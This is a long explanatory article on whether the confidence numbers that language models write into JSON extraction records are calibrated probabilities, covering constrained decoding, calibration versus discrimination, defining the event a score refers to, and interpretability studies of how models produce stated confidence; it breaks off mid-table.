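# Confidence numbers in structured model outputs: whether they are probabilities, and how to test them

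## What a confidence field is and what calibration means

A confidence field is the part of a language model's answer where the model writes how sure it is of that answer, usually as a number from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. It is used in structured output, where the answer is a record with named fields, usually written in JSON, so that other software can read it. Companies use structured output to extract data from invoices, contracts and forms, and adding a confidence field takes only a line or two in the request.

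A record from an invoice might look like this (the invoice is invented):

```json
{
  "invoice_number": {"value": "INV-20817",        "confidence": 0.98},
  "vendor_name":    {"value": "Halden Paper Ltd", "confidence": 0.97},
  "issue_date":     {"value": "2026-08-14",       "confidence": 0.95},
  "total_due":      {"value": 4310.00,            "confidence": 0.92}
}
```

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, used this kind of prompt to get a value and a confidence for each of 19 invoice fields.

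Payment software may use the confidence numbers to approve an invoice when every field is at 0.90 or above and hold the rest. A clerk may also use them to sort the held invoices, starting with the least certain. Jin and colleagues point out that approving a wrong amount is a financial and compliance error, while holding a correct amount for the clerk wastes a little time.

The record doesn't define what 0.92 means. A reader could take it as a 92 percent chance that the total is right, where "right" might mean that it matches the printed invoice. Other definitions of "right" would give other probabilities. Whether 0.92 can be read as a probability depends on how it was produced and how often totals with that score have been right on real invoices.

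### How the number gets into the record

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt, the invoice and what it has written so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates both the total `4310.00` and the confidence `0.92` that follows it this way, with no separate check of the invoice in between.

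The schema specifies which fields the record must contain and the type of each. It can require a confidence field to be a number and, according to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, can also set a minimum and a maximum. Constrained decoding enforces the schema. After every token, the software works out which tokens may come next and sets the probability of all others to zero. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains this with a schema that has a single field called `value`. An opening brace is a valid first token, but once the model has written `{"val`, another brace would make the record invalid.

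The formula is short. In the notation of *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026), slightly simplified, p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, and the software draws instead from

q(v) = p(v) / Z if the schema allows v, and q(v) = 0 if it does not,

where Z is the sum of p over the allowed tokens. Suppose that after `"confidence":` the model gives `0.9` a probability of 0.60, `"high"` 0.25 and `0.8` 0.15, treating each as one token. The schema wants a number, so `"high"` drops out and Z is 0.75. The other two rise to 0.80 and 0.20. The model favoured `0.9` over `0.8` by four to one before the masking and favours it by four to one afterwards. No information about the invoice has entered.

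Constrained decoding works very well for making output follow a schema. In OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, one model reached 93 percent compliance with training alone and 100 percent with constrained decoding added. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises compliance by the same technique, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) also promises compliance. Output can still fail to match the schema if the model refuses or its reply is cut off, but otherwise a developer who asks for a number between 0 and 1 will get one.

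Enforcing a schema doesn't guarantee that the values are correct. OpenAI lists mistakes in the values as a limitation of its method, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a record can conform to its schema and still be factually false. In a confidence field, the mask allows 0.12 and 0.99 alike. The wording of a key can also change the value that follows, because the key comes first and becomes part of the text that the model continues.

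A strict schema also makes it harder for the model to leave a blank. OpenAI requires every field to be mandatory, although developers can allow "null" as a value, and warns that input unrelated to the schema can lead the model to invent content. In the forum thread *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a team testing GPT-5.2 with an invoice schema reported that the model filled fields with made-up data when the input was empty or meaningless, even though their instructions told it to leave fields at default values if it found nothing to extract. This is weak evidence, because the team saw the problem in OpenAI's web playground but could not reproduce it by calling the model directly.

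*Structured Output Confidence Score*, a post on the same forum, describes a schema with a numeric field defined as "Your confidence (0-100) that this load data is correct". The developer reported that the numbers were far too high, and that the model sometimes returned "100" for gibberish input, and asked how to word the definition better. One post cannot establish how often this happens, but it does show that a confidence value can satisfy the schema, which requires only a number, even when the input gives no basis for confidence.

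### Three quantities called confidence

The confidence number in the record is *verbalized confidence*, which the model generates as text like the rest of its output, and it can be high for a wrong value. Jin and colleagues describe a payment advice for which Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite returned the paying company as the billed customer, with an average confidence of 0.988 over five runs. Qwen3.6-27B returned the right customer with a confidence of 0.950, so picking the answer with the higher confidence would have meant picking the wrong one.

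*Token probability* is the probability that the model assigned to the text it wrote. If the total came out as three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.99 and 0.98, the probability of the whole string is their product, about 0.87. Some developers use an average over the tokens instead, and some services do not expose these figures at all. The quantity measures how expected the text was, given everything before it. A smudged 3 that looks exactly like an 8 may produce a very expected 8. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, makes the same point about optical character recognition, the step that turns a scanned page into text: a model that faithfully copies garbled text will have high token probabilities for a wrong answer. (The digits of the confidence field have token probabilities of their own, so a model can write "0.92" when it gave that string a probability of only 0.4. The two numbers answer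 different questions.)

*Sampling agreement* requires running the model several times on the same input, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If four runs out of five return 4310.00, the agreement is 0.8. This catches errors that vary from run to run but misses those that recur. Jin and colleagues found that in many of their extraction errors, the model returned the same wrong value every time, so agreement was perfect. Agreement is also coarse, since five runs allow only a few different scores, and five runs cost five times as much as one.

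All three produce a number between 0 and 1, or something easily converted to one, but the way it is produced doesn't guarantee that it is the probability that the value is right.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if the stated probability agrees with the observed frequency: of the cases that received 0.8, 80 percent turn out to be right, and likewise for every other score. In symbols,

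P(correct | stated c) = c.

The left side is the share of correct values among all values with stated confidence c. If 200 invoice totals each have a stated confidence of 0.92 and 184 of them match the printed invoice, the score is calibrated at that level. If only 150 match, the share correct is 75 percent and the stated confidence is 17 points too high.

Discrimination, unlike calibration, measures only how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Suppose four fields have confidence scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only the first two are right. The ranking is perfect, so a clerk who checks the lowest scores first finds both errors immediately. Calibration is poor, because the scores average 0.975 but only half the values are right. Payment software that approves any score above 0.90 would approve all four values, including the two wrong ones.

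A confidence score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting a queue. This happens, for example, when 73 percent of the values in a collection are right and the model writes 0.73 in every confidence field.

Kumar's measurements show how much discrimination and calibration can differ on real documents. GPT-4o had extracted 267 fields from business invoices, 73.4 percent of them correctly. Kumar compared the three kinds of confidence on these fields with a classifier he had trained on 40 measurements of the model's output and the page. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a random correct value scores above a random wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy over groups of similar scores, so lower is better.

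| Score | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability (average log-probability) | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Sampling agreement, five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Trained classifier, before any correction | 0.928 | 0.199 |

The classifier is far better than the other methods in the table at ranking fields by how likely they are to be wrong, but its numbers are further from the observed frequencies than the confidence numbers the model wrote in its output. Sampling agreement is the best calibrated of the four methods but is mediocre at identifying which field is wrong.

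The differences in AUROC among the first three rows are weak evidence, since the test covered only one model and about 71 errors. Jin and colleagues tested two models on three document collections, with between 1,666 and 5,141 fields per test. Verbalized confidence reached an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74 and sampling agreement 0.54 to 0.73, with agreement scoring higher in only two of the six combinations. So the extra runs needed for sampling agreement do not reliably improve the ranking. Both signals carry some information about which values are wrong, but very little in several of these tests.

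Calibration is a property of a score over a population of cases, so it can't be judged from one record. If the score is calibrated, about 8 in every 100 totals marked 0.92 will be wrong, so whether a particular one is right or wrong is not enough to show whether the score is calibrated. The ends of the scale are exceptions. For example, a single wrong value refutes a confidence of 100 percent.

A claim that a score is calibrated is incomplete unless it names the documents, because a score can be well calibrated on one kind of document and poorly calibrated on another. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to estimate the probability that an extracted value is correct, using features read from a second model as it located the value on the page. This target, P(correct | features), conditions on more detail than the stated number alone. The simplest version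 had a calibration error of 0.008 on documents from the same collections as the training data, but 0.295 on filings by foreign agents, a kind of form absent from the training data.

A score can also be calibrated overall but wrong for each kind of field. For example, if a data set has equal numbers of vendor names and totals, all scored 0.92, and 84 percent of the names and all of the totals are right, then the score matches the overall accuracy of 92 percent. But it is too high for the names and too low for the totals. A company that uses the names to decide whom to pay would find 16 percent of them wrong, twice the rate the score implies.

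### Scores from outside the generated record

Some vendors now sell confidence scores that the model does not write into its answer. Box, which stores and manages documents for businesses, added such scores to its extraction service, Box Extract, in January (Box, 2026). Box's developer page *Confidence level* shows an example response with the extracted values in one object and the scores in another. The document's title has a score of 0.875 and its type has a score of 0.5. Nanonets' *Confidence scoring* describes a similar format, with the scores in a separate metadata block and a label for their source, which can be token probabilities, character recognition or layout.

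Box describes its scores as "calibrated to approximate real-world correctness probabilities", so a score of 0.875 should mean an 87.5 percent chance of being right. Box produces the scores by requesting several responses from the model, under different prompts and configurations, and measuring how consistent they are, which is a form of sampling agreement. The scores in its published examples are 0.375, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, all eighths, as one would expect from counting agreement over eight runs. But Box does not state the number of runs, and the examples may be only illustrations, since one of them appears in two places with the same timestamp and different scores. If the score is simply the share of runs that agree, someone would have to check documents to find out whether answers on which seven of eight runs agree are correct 87.5 percent of the time. Box reports no such test on its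 pages about the feature.

Box suggests that customers accept values with confidence scores of 0.90 or above and review those below 0.70, but it calls these thresholds a starting point. It tells developers to track how often high-confidence extractions are correct on their own documents. Box includes the scores only in the response and doesn't store them, so customers who want to run this check have to save them from the first day.

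## Stating which event the number is about

Box advises developers to track how often high-confidence extractions are correct, but leaves them to decide what "correct" means. Any schema with a field named only "confidence" has the same gap. If the field is read as a probability, no fact about the invoice, the supplier or the payment would make 0.92 true or false, so nobody can test the number until someone specifies which event it refers to.

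### What a probability needs

A probability is always the probability of some event, and the word "confidence" doesn't name one. Suppose an auditor collects 200 invoice totals with a score of 0.92 to check whether that number is right. She can't sort them into those where the event happened and those where it didn't, because she doesn't know what the event is.

Anyone testing the score needs to know which invoices to count, as well as which event the score is about. For example, among totals scored 0.92, the model might read 96 percent correctly on PDF files and 76 percent on photographed receipts. If four-fifths of these totals come from PDFs, 92 percent of them are right and the score is calibrated. If photographs make up half, only 86 percent are right and the score is too high, even though the model reads each kind of page as well as before.

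A probability also depends on the information used to estimate it. Given only the invoice, there may be a 92 percent chance that the company owes 4,310.00. A clerk who also has the purchase order, which lists 3,410.00, would put the chance far lower. Both figures can be right because they are based on different information.

Written out in full, the statement is

P(E | I) = 0.92 for cases drawn from D,

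where E is the event, I the information and D the population of cases. A bare confidence field supplies only the 0.92.

Some people treat a probability as a degree of belief about a single case. On that view, 0.92 can be defined without a population of cases, but it must be about a particular event and based on a particular body of information. Checking it still requires a population of cases.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) state a similar requirement in *Decision-Centric Research*. They trained a small model to make choices for AI systems that carry out research, such as which experiment to run next. They write that confidence needs "a clear referent", which could be that the selected action is correct or that a set of suggested actions includes an appropriate one. These are different events, and the second is easier to satisfy.

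### Four events for one invoice total

For the `total_due` field, a team could reasonably mean any of these:

- *The total matches the printed text.* This fails if the model misreads a digit or copies the subtotal.
- *The total matches an annotator's label.* Annotators are the people who record the right answers for a test set. They may follow a convention, such as recording the balance after a deposit, and they make typing errors.
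- *The total is the amount the company truly owes.* A supplier can print the wrong price or bill for goods that never arrived, so a perfectly read total can still be wrong.
- *Nobody ever reverses the payment.* This depends on what people do afterwards. An overpayment may go unnoticed, and a company may reverse a payment of the right amount because it went to the wrong bank account.

In an invented example, a model gives each of 1,000 totals a confidence of 0.90, the company pays them all as extracted, and someone later determines whether each of the four events occurred for every total.

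| Event | True for | Share | The score of 0.90 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the printed text | 940 | 94% | 4 points too low |
| Matches the annotator's label | 880 | 88% | nearly right (2 points too high) |
| Is the amount truly owed | 810 | 81% | 9 points too high |
| Nobody reverses the payment | 970 | 97% | 7 points too low |

The model's output is the same in every row. A team that checks it against what is printed would raise the score to 0.94, while a team that checks it against what the company owes would lower it to 0.81. If the people who approve payments use the first team's score, they will be relying on a number even further from 0.81 than the original.

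The gap between the last two rows is the most expensive. The company paid a wrong amount on 190 invoices but reversed only 30 payments, so at least 160 wrong payments were never reversed. Someone who judged the score by reversals would call it too cautious.

The choice of event also affects how well the score ranks the invoices. A smudged digit makes a misreading more likely but doesn't affect whether the supplier overcharged. A score that ranks smudged pages lowest could therefore be good at finding misread totals without helping to find inflated ones.

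### One field or the whole record

A schema can have a confidence for each field, one for the whole record, or both. Field and record confidences are about different events even when "right" means the same thing throughout, because a record is right only if every field in it is.

The invoice record at the start had field scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.92. Suppose each score is the true probability that its field matches the print. If errors in different fields are independent, the chance that all four match is the product, about 0.83. Errors often aren't independent, since a bad scan can spoil several fields at once. Even so, the chance can't be below 0.82, which is 1 minus the sum of the four error probabilities, or above 0.92, the lowest score.

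The average of the four scores is 0.955, which is outside that range. An average of field scores is never lower than the lowest score, so it overstates the probability that the whole record is right unless all the scores are equal and the fields always fail together. The overstatement grows with the number of fields. With 19 fields at 0.98 each and independent errors, only about 68 percent of records would be entirely right.

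This ambiguity appeared in a published speech standard, W3C's *Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004), which defines a language for writing telephone menus that callers answer by speaking. A post on a W3C mailing list (2007) quotes its definition of a field's confidence as a number from 0.0, "minimum confidence", to 1.0, "maximum confidence". Under that definition, a platform may copy the confidence for the caller's whole utterance into the field, and any more specific interpretation is "platform-dependent". If a developer moved a menu to another platform, the same confidence threshold could therefore mean something different.

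### Whether the model infers the event from context

A developer might object that spelling out the event is pedantic. If the prompt is "extract the invoice total" and the field next to the total is named "confidence", a capable model will treat that field as the chance that the total matches the invoice. People fill in such gaps all the time, and models learn from text that people wrote.

This may be true of a given model and schema, and a team can test whether it is. If the model already infers the obvious event, spelling that event out should barely change the numbers.

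In one recent test, it changed them a lot. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on images with simulated fog. It compared three ways of asking two small models for their confidence. In dense fog, with visibility at 1.95 metres, both models did badly on one of the tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Main wording | "How likely it is that your answer is correct" | "If the image is too unclear to be sure, give a low number" |
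|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Naming the event lowered one model's average by 17 points and raised the other's by 5. Qwen's average was highest when it was told to give a low number for unclear images, even though the images were so unclear that it was wrong nearly four times in five. These are very small models tested on very unclear images, so the sizes of the shifts may not carry over to large models reading invoices. The shifts also don't prove that the models interpreted the three requests as being about different events, because the numbers may depend only on the wording. Either way, the context did not determine which event the number was about, and stating the event did not make the number accurate.

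*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that verbalized confidence is not very robust to changes in the request, but that larger models give more stable scores. It measured stability as the correlation between scores under different wordings. Scores can be highly correlated even if one wording produces scores 0.10 higher throughout, and a shift like that could change which outputs pass a cutoff of 0.90.

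Results on quiz questions are also weak evidence about invoices. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used an explicit prompt. It shows the model a multiple-choice question and the model's earlier answer, then asks for one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a range of probabilities. The prompt explains that each class reflects the probability that the answer is correct. "Correct" has one meaning there because a multiple-choice question has an answer key, but it has at least four meanings for an invoice total.

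A team can test its own schema with documents on which the candidate events should have different probabilities, such as invoices with a clearly printed total that doesn't equal the sum of the lines. The confidence number should stay high on these invoices if it is about the printed text, and fall if it is about the amount owed. Running the same invoices with the confidence field undefined, and then with each event spelled out, would show which definition, if any, the undefined field resembles. The result would apply only to that model and schema, so the team would need to repeat the test after changing either.

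Even if a model always inferred the same event, the developer who writes the payment rule and the clerk who sees the score on a screen would also have to infer one, and they might choose a different event.

### Whether there is a belief behind the number

The objection also assumes that the model has some degree of confidence to report. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a *credence*. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims about researchers who attribute credences to models.

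Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that when researchers say "the model is 75 percent confident", they generally mean it literally. Keeling and Street reject the reading that the sentence is shorthand for a token probability, because researchers attribute confidence in propositions about the world, such as who directed *Fight Club*, and not only in which token comes next. They also reject the reading that it means only that someone has got a calibrated number out of the model, because many of these researchers say they want honest models and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person.

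The metaphysical claim is that models may well have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street set aside what models write about their own confidence, because models learn to mimic human text and might produce such reports whether or not they have credences. They give more weight to experiments in which a small network, trained on a model's internal activity, predicts better than chance whether a statement is true. The model therefore contains information about truth, but that information need not be a belief, and even a belief need not come in degrees.

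Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them. This applies to all three of the quantities that developers call confidence:

- *Verbalized confidence* comes from random sampling, so the same model could write 0.92 on one run and 0.85 on the next. By itself this is a modest objection, since a noisy instrument can still be informative, and Keeling and Street go on to consider the spread of answers over many runs.
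- *Sampling agreement* depends on settings that the user chooses. Restricting the model to its likeliest tokens makes it look consistent whatever its credences are. Keeling and Street think neutral settings could remove this distortion, but they find no account of why the spread of answers should then reflect a credence.
- *Token probabilities* belong to strings of text, while credences belong to propositions. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same thing, so one could add up their probabilities. But there is no obvious way to combine a 70 percent probability of "Yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably", and rewording the question changes the figures.

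Later evidence is mixed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concluded that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helps predict what they do in decision problems, and that the probabilities these models state are relatively good measurements of their beliefs. This is a test of prediction, whereas Keeling and Street ask about something more demanding, an internal state that causes the behaviour. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Freedman and Toni that the credences models report violate basic axioms of probability. One such axiom is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. If a model wrote 0.9 for "the total is 4,310.00" and 0.3 for "the total is not 4,310.00", at least one number would be wrong under any definition of the event.

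A team that processes invoices doesn't have to settle whether models have credences. Keeling and Street say that if the aim is to get calibrated numbers, it doesn't matter whether the numbers reflect credences. A barometer has no beliefs about rain, but its readings help to predict rain because people have compared them with the weather. If models have no credences, the number in the confidence field is a score like a barometer reading, and comparing it with outcomes can show which events it predicts and how well.

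Naming the event matters even more if the model has no credence behind the number. A credence would be about some proposition, even if nobody outside the model knew which one. Without one, nothing inside the model determines which event 0.92 refers to, so the only definition is the one the team writes down.

### Standards that separate likelihood from confidence

US intelligence agencies had this problem long before language models. *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), a directive known as ICD 203, directs their analysts to state how likely an event is separately from how confident they are in the basis for that judgment.

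The directive defines likelihood terms by probability range. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. Confidence depends on factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. The directive also asks them to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, so that someone can later assess the analysts' accuracy.

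The same distinction applies to invoices. A perfectly legible invoice may print two different totals, and each may have close to a 50% chance of being correct. A single "confidence" field can't express both how legible the page is and how likely the extracted total is to be correct, and a reader who sees 0.5 would probably assume the scan was poor.

According to a National Intelligence University paper (2024), with information up to April 2019, agencies still disagreed about the criteria for confidence after the 2015 version of ICD 203 moved likelihood and confidence into separate statements. The 2007 version had required confidence levels but did not define them. Most agencies agreed on the labels high, moderate and low but not on the criteria. All of them put the main weight on the quality of the sources, while some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question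 or the risk of deception. The paper also doubts that likelihood and confidence are fully separable, because it considers it nonsensical to call an invasion almost certain and then express low confidence in that judgment. Adding a second field to a schema likewise won't help if the field is as undefined as the first.

An earlier scheme used separate notations for probability and confidence. According to an article published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began an experiment in January 1976 that used percentages for the probability that a judgment was valid. The National Intelligence University adds that letters stood for the analyst's confidence in the source material. The DIA later dropped the scheme.

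Software standards vary in how precisely they define confidence. A proposal on an OASIS mailing list, for a format for exchanging information about cyber threats, defined it as a whole number from 0 to 100 for the producer's confidence "in the correctness of their data". The proposal mapped this number both to words for likelihood and to a scale for the credibility of information, so it combined on one scale two things that ICD 203 separates. *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has a similar confidence score but adds a separate "opinion" value for whether other sources corroborate the information. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, comes closest to naming an event, defining confidence as the likelihood that a finding accurately identifies the behaviour or issue "that it was intended to identify". But this definition doesn't specify who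 decides whether the identification was accurate, or which findings to count.

### Reporting labels without calling them calibrated

A team can publish confidence scores honestly before checking them, as Wang (2026) mostly does in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*. Wang used a language model to extract about 5.5 million facts, such as water temperature or toxicity, about tropical plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. The pipeline dropped low-confidence facts. Wang reports that the model labelled 81.57 percent of the remaining facts high confidence and 18.43 percent medium, and calls this "descriptive, not a calibration claim", because nobody has checked the two groups against the truth.

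Where Wang does check the data, he names the event each time:

| Event | Facts checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The quoted evidence appears word for word in the source text | 5,427,588 | 90.12% |
| The quote supports the extracted value | 100 | 100 of 100 |
| The value matches the biology of the species | 50, all on toxicity | 50 of 50 |

Wang did the two small checks alone, on his own system, so they are weak evidence of accuracy. But they separate questions that a single "accuracy" figure would combine. The distinction matters here because another language model wrote the source text. A fact can match that text exactly and still be false about the animal, just as a total can match the invoice and still not be what the company owes.

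The second check covered 50 facts labeled high and 50 labeled medium, and all 100 passed. With no failures in either group, the check can't show whether facts labeled high are more reliable than those labeled medium. Wang nevertheless recommends that users keep only the high-confidence facts, which the evidence doesn't yet support. Doing so would also remove more than half of the facts about toxicity to pets, since only 41 percent of those are labeled high.

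### A specification for the field

A team can close the gap by writing down seven things before it uses a confidence field. Some of them are easy to underestimate.

*Who decides* whether the event happened can change what a good result means. Zeng and colleagues report that their model chose correctly in 89.4 percent of test cases, but fixed rules had generated the labels that counted as correct. On 60 cases from an earlier version of the benchmark, another model that answered without seeing the labels agreed with only 15 of them. The 89.4 percent therefore measures how often the model agreed with the rules, and does not measure how often an experienced researcher would make the same choices.

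*By when* matters for any event that can still change. "Nobody ever reverses the payment" has no date on which it becomes true, so nobody can record it as an outcome. Replacing "ever" with a time limit, such as "within 90 days", supplies that date.

*How the number was produced* should include the sampling settings as well as the model and prompt, because Keeling and Street's argument about settings applies to any score computed from repeated runs.

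An invented company might fill in the specification like this:

| Item | Entry for `total_due` |
|---|---|
| Event | The value equals the total payable printed on the invoice, to the cent |
| Who decides it | Two clerks who read the invoice without seeing the model's value or score; a third settles disagreements |
| By when | Five working days after extraction |
| Population | PDF invoices in English from existing suppliers; no photographs or credit notes |
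| Information the model had | The page images only, without purchase orders or earlier invoices |
| How the number was produced | The model wrote it in the same reply as the value; the team records the model version, prompt version and sampling settings |
| Decision it serves | Whether to copy the total into the accounts without a clerk retyping it |

The last entry limits how the company can use the score. It can save typing, but to authorise a payment the company needs to know whether it owes the money, and the model was not given the purchase order. Authorising the payment needs a separate check and, if the company wants a probability for it, a second field with its own specification. Names such as `p_total_matches_print` and `p_total_owed` would distinguish the two fields.

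## How a model comes to write the number

The number a model writes in a confidence field depends on what the model computed while reading and answering, on the schema and the wording of the request, and on which numbers its training made likely. Defining the event that the field refers to doesn't control the number.

### Signals inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At every layer, it has a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, and it uses the activations of earlier tokens to compute those of later ones. Researchers can record activations while a model runs, or overwrite some of them to see whether the output changes. If it does, those activations help to produce the output. This work needs models whose internals are public, so the evidence comes from open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, which are smaller than the leading commercial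 ones.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model works out its confidence. The model could do this only on request, by looking back at the question and answer, or it could do it while answering and keep the result. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's short answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. A model reads from left to right, so at the line break it has not yet reached the instructions. If it works out its confidence only on request, changing its activations at the line break shouldn't affect the rating.

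In Gemma 3 27B, changing the activations at the line break changed the rating. The researchers computed the average difference in activations between questions with high ratings and questions with low ones. Adding this difference at the line break raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, but doing the same one token later had no effect. When they copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same.

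With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, Kumaran and colleagues then blocked particular tokens from using each other's activations. Blocking the final colon from using the line break's activations changed up to 21 percent of the ratings. Blocking it from using a neighbouring token's, as a control, changed about 10 percent, as did blocking it from using those of the question and answer. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored assessment without re-examining its answer. They call this the dominant route, not the only one, and the modest difference between 21 and 10 percent leaves room for others.

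The stored assessment contains more than token probability. The activations at the line break accounted for 38 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together accounted for 10 percent. Gemma's ratings were moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. The line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and, in most of the tests, in Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In an invoice record, the closest equivalent to the line break would be the punctuation between the value and the word `"confidence"`, but the study used quiz and maths questions, not JSON.

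A stored assessment may still be a poor guide to correctness. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B for one signal of how likely the model is to answer correctly and another of how much confidence it will state. To measure the first, they ran each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They trained a probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict that share before the model began to answer. In Qwen, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with accuracy, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. Another probe predicted the number the model would write when asked how confident it was.

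The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions, a and b, agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The similarity between the direction that predicted accuracy and the direction that predicted stated confidence stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The model's activations contained a usable estimate of its accuracy, but the direction that predicted the written number was almost unrelated to that estimate.

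Miao and Ungar also pushed activations along a confidence direction while the model wrote its number. These are the average confidence percentages on MATH, a set of competition maths problems:

| Model | Pushed down | Left alone | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 65 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 45 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 66 | 93 |

The problems were the same in every column, so the stated confidence can move across most of the scale even when difficulty doesn't change. The effect was weaker for Qwen on the other question sets, where the same push moved the average confidence by roughly 12 to 22 points in total.

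Perpendicular probe directions don't prove that stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Activations tend to vary together, so two probes with nearly perpendicular weights can still give correlated readings. Timing also matters, because Miao and Ungar asked for confidence either without a solution or before one, so their models were forecasting, whereas Gemma was rating an answer already written. Still, when they used the accuracy probe to set how far to shift each number, calibration error on MATH fell from 0.15–0.36 to 0.03–0.11. The models therefore contained information that could have improved their stated confidence, but the numbers did not fully reflect it.

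In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that push the confidence number up when the answer is wrong. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their answers from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they copied the conversation and replaced the answer with the correct one. They selected the cases where this made high numbers much less likely relative to low ones, then compared the two versions to trace which components produced the difference.

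They found a small set, mostly in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6 percent of the total, eliminated 74 to 79 percent of the preference for high numbers. Weakening the ten most important components while the model wrote its rating reduced calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. The gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller. These figures don't show that the ratings became more useful for identifying wrong answers, because lowering every rating also reduces calibration error in models this overconfident.

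A control experiment showed that, in the selected cases, the components raised confidence in the answer the model had settled on, whether or not it was true. In one case, Qwen had given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", when he was a politician. Across the selected cases, putting in the true answer lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.5 points on the researchers' scale. A plausible wrong answer such as "priest" lowered it by 7.7, and an absurd one such as "board game" by 8.7. These similar drops count against the explanation that confidence fell because the model recognised the true answer as different from its own mistake.

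Together, the three studies suggest that a model can have information about whether it is right, that the number reflects some of this information, and that other influences distort the number as the model writes it. This fits Kumar's finding that verbalized confidence on invoices was informative but poorly calibrated.

### What a required field does

The schema can change the number even if the signal inside the model stays the same. Suppose the scan is blank and, after `"confidence":`, the model assigns probabilities of 0.90 to `"unknown"`, 0.07 to `0.9` and 0.03 to `0.5`, with each treated as one token. The schema rules out `"unknown"`, so the record has a 70 percent chance of containing 0.9 and a 30 percent chance of containing 0.5.

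A record produced this way doesn't show the 90 percent probability that the model assigned to "unknown", so it looks exactly like one from a model that strongly favoured 0.9 from the start. Allowing `null` in the schema lets the model answer without a number, but this only helps if the model uses `null`.

When a model replies in free text, the developer can see when it fails to give a number. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked small models for a confidence number without constraining the format. With one wording of the task, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in only 0.2 percent of its replies on a sentiment task and 4.6 percent on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. With other wordings, it often gave a readable number in every reply. A strict schema would have turned almost all of the unreadable replies into numbers, hiding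 the failure from the developer.

### Key names as instructions

The name of a field can act as an instruction to the model. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* tested this on school maths problems, using records with a field for the reasoning and a field for the answer. The study changed the name of the reasoning field from `steps` to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". Everything else about the structure of the record stayed the same. In one condition, the new name appeared only in the schema that the software enforced, and in another it also appeared in the prompt. Three of the seven models gave these percentages of correct answers:

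| Model | Neutral name | New name in the enforced schema only | New name in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 79.4 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 68.5 |

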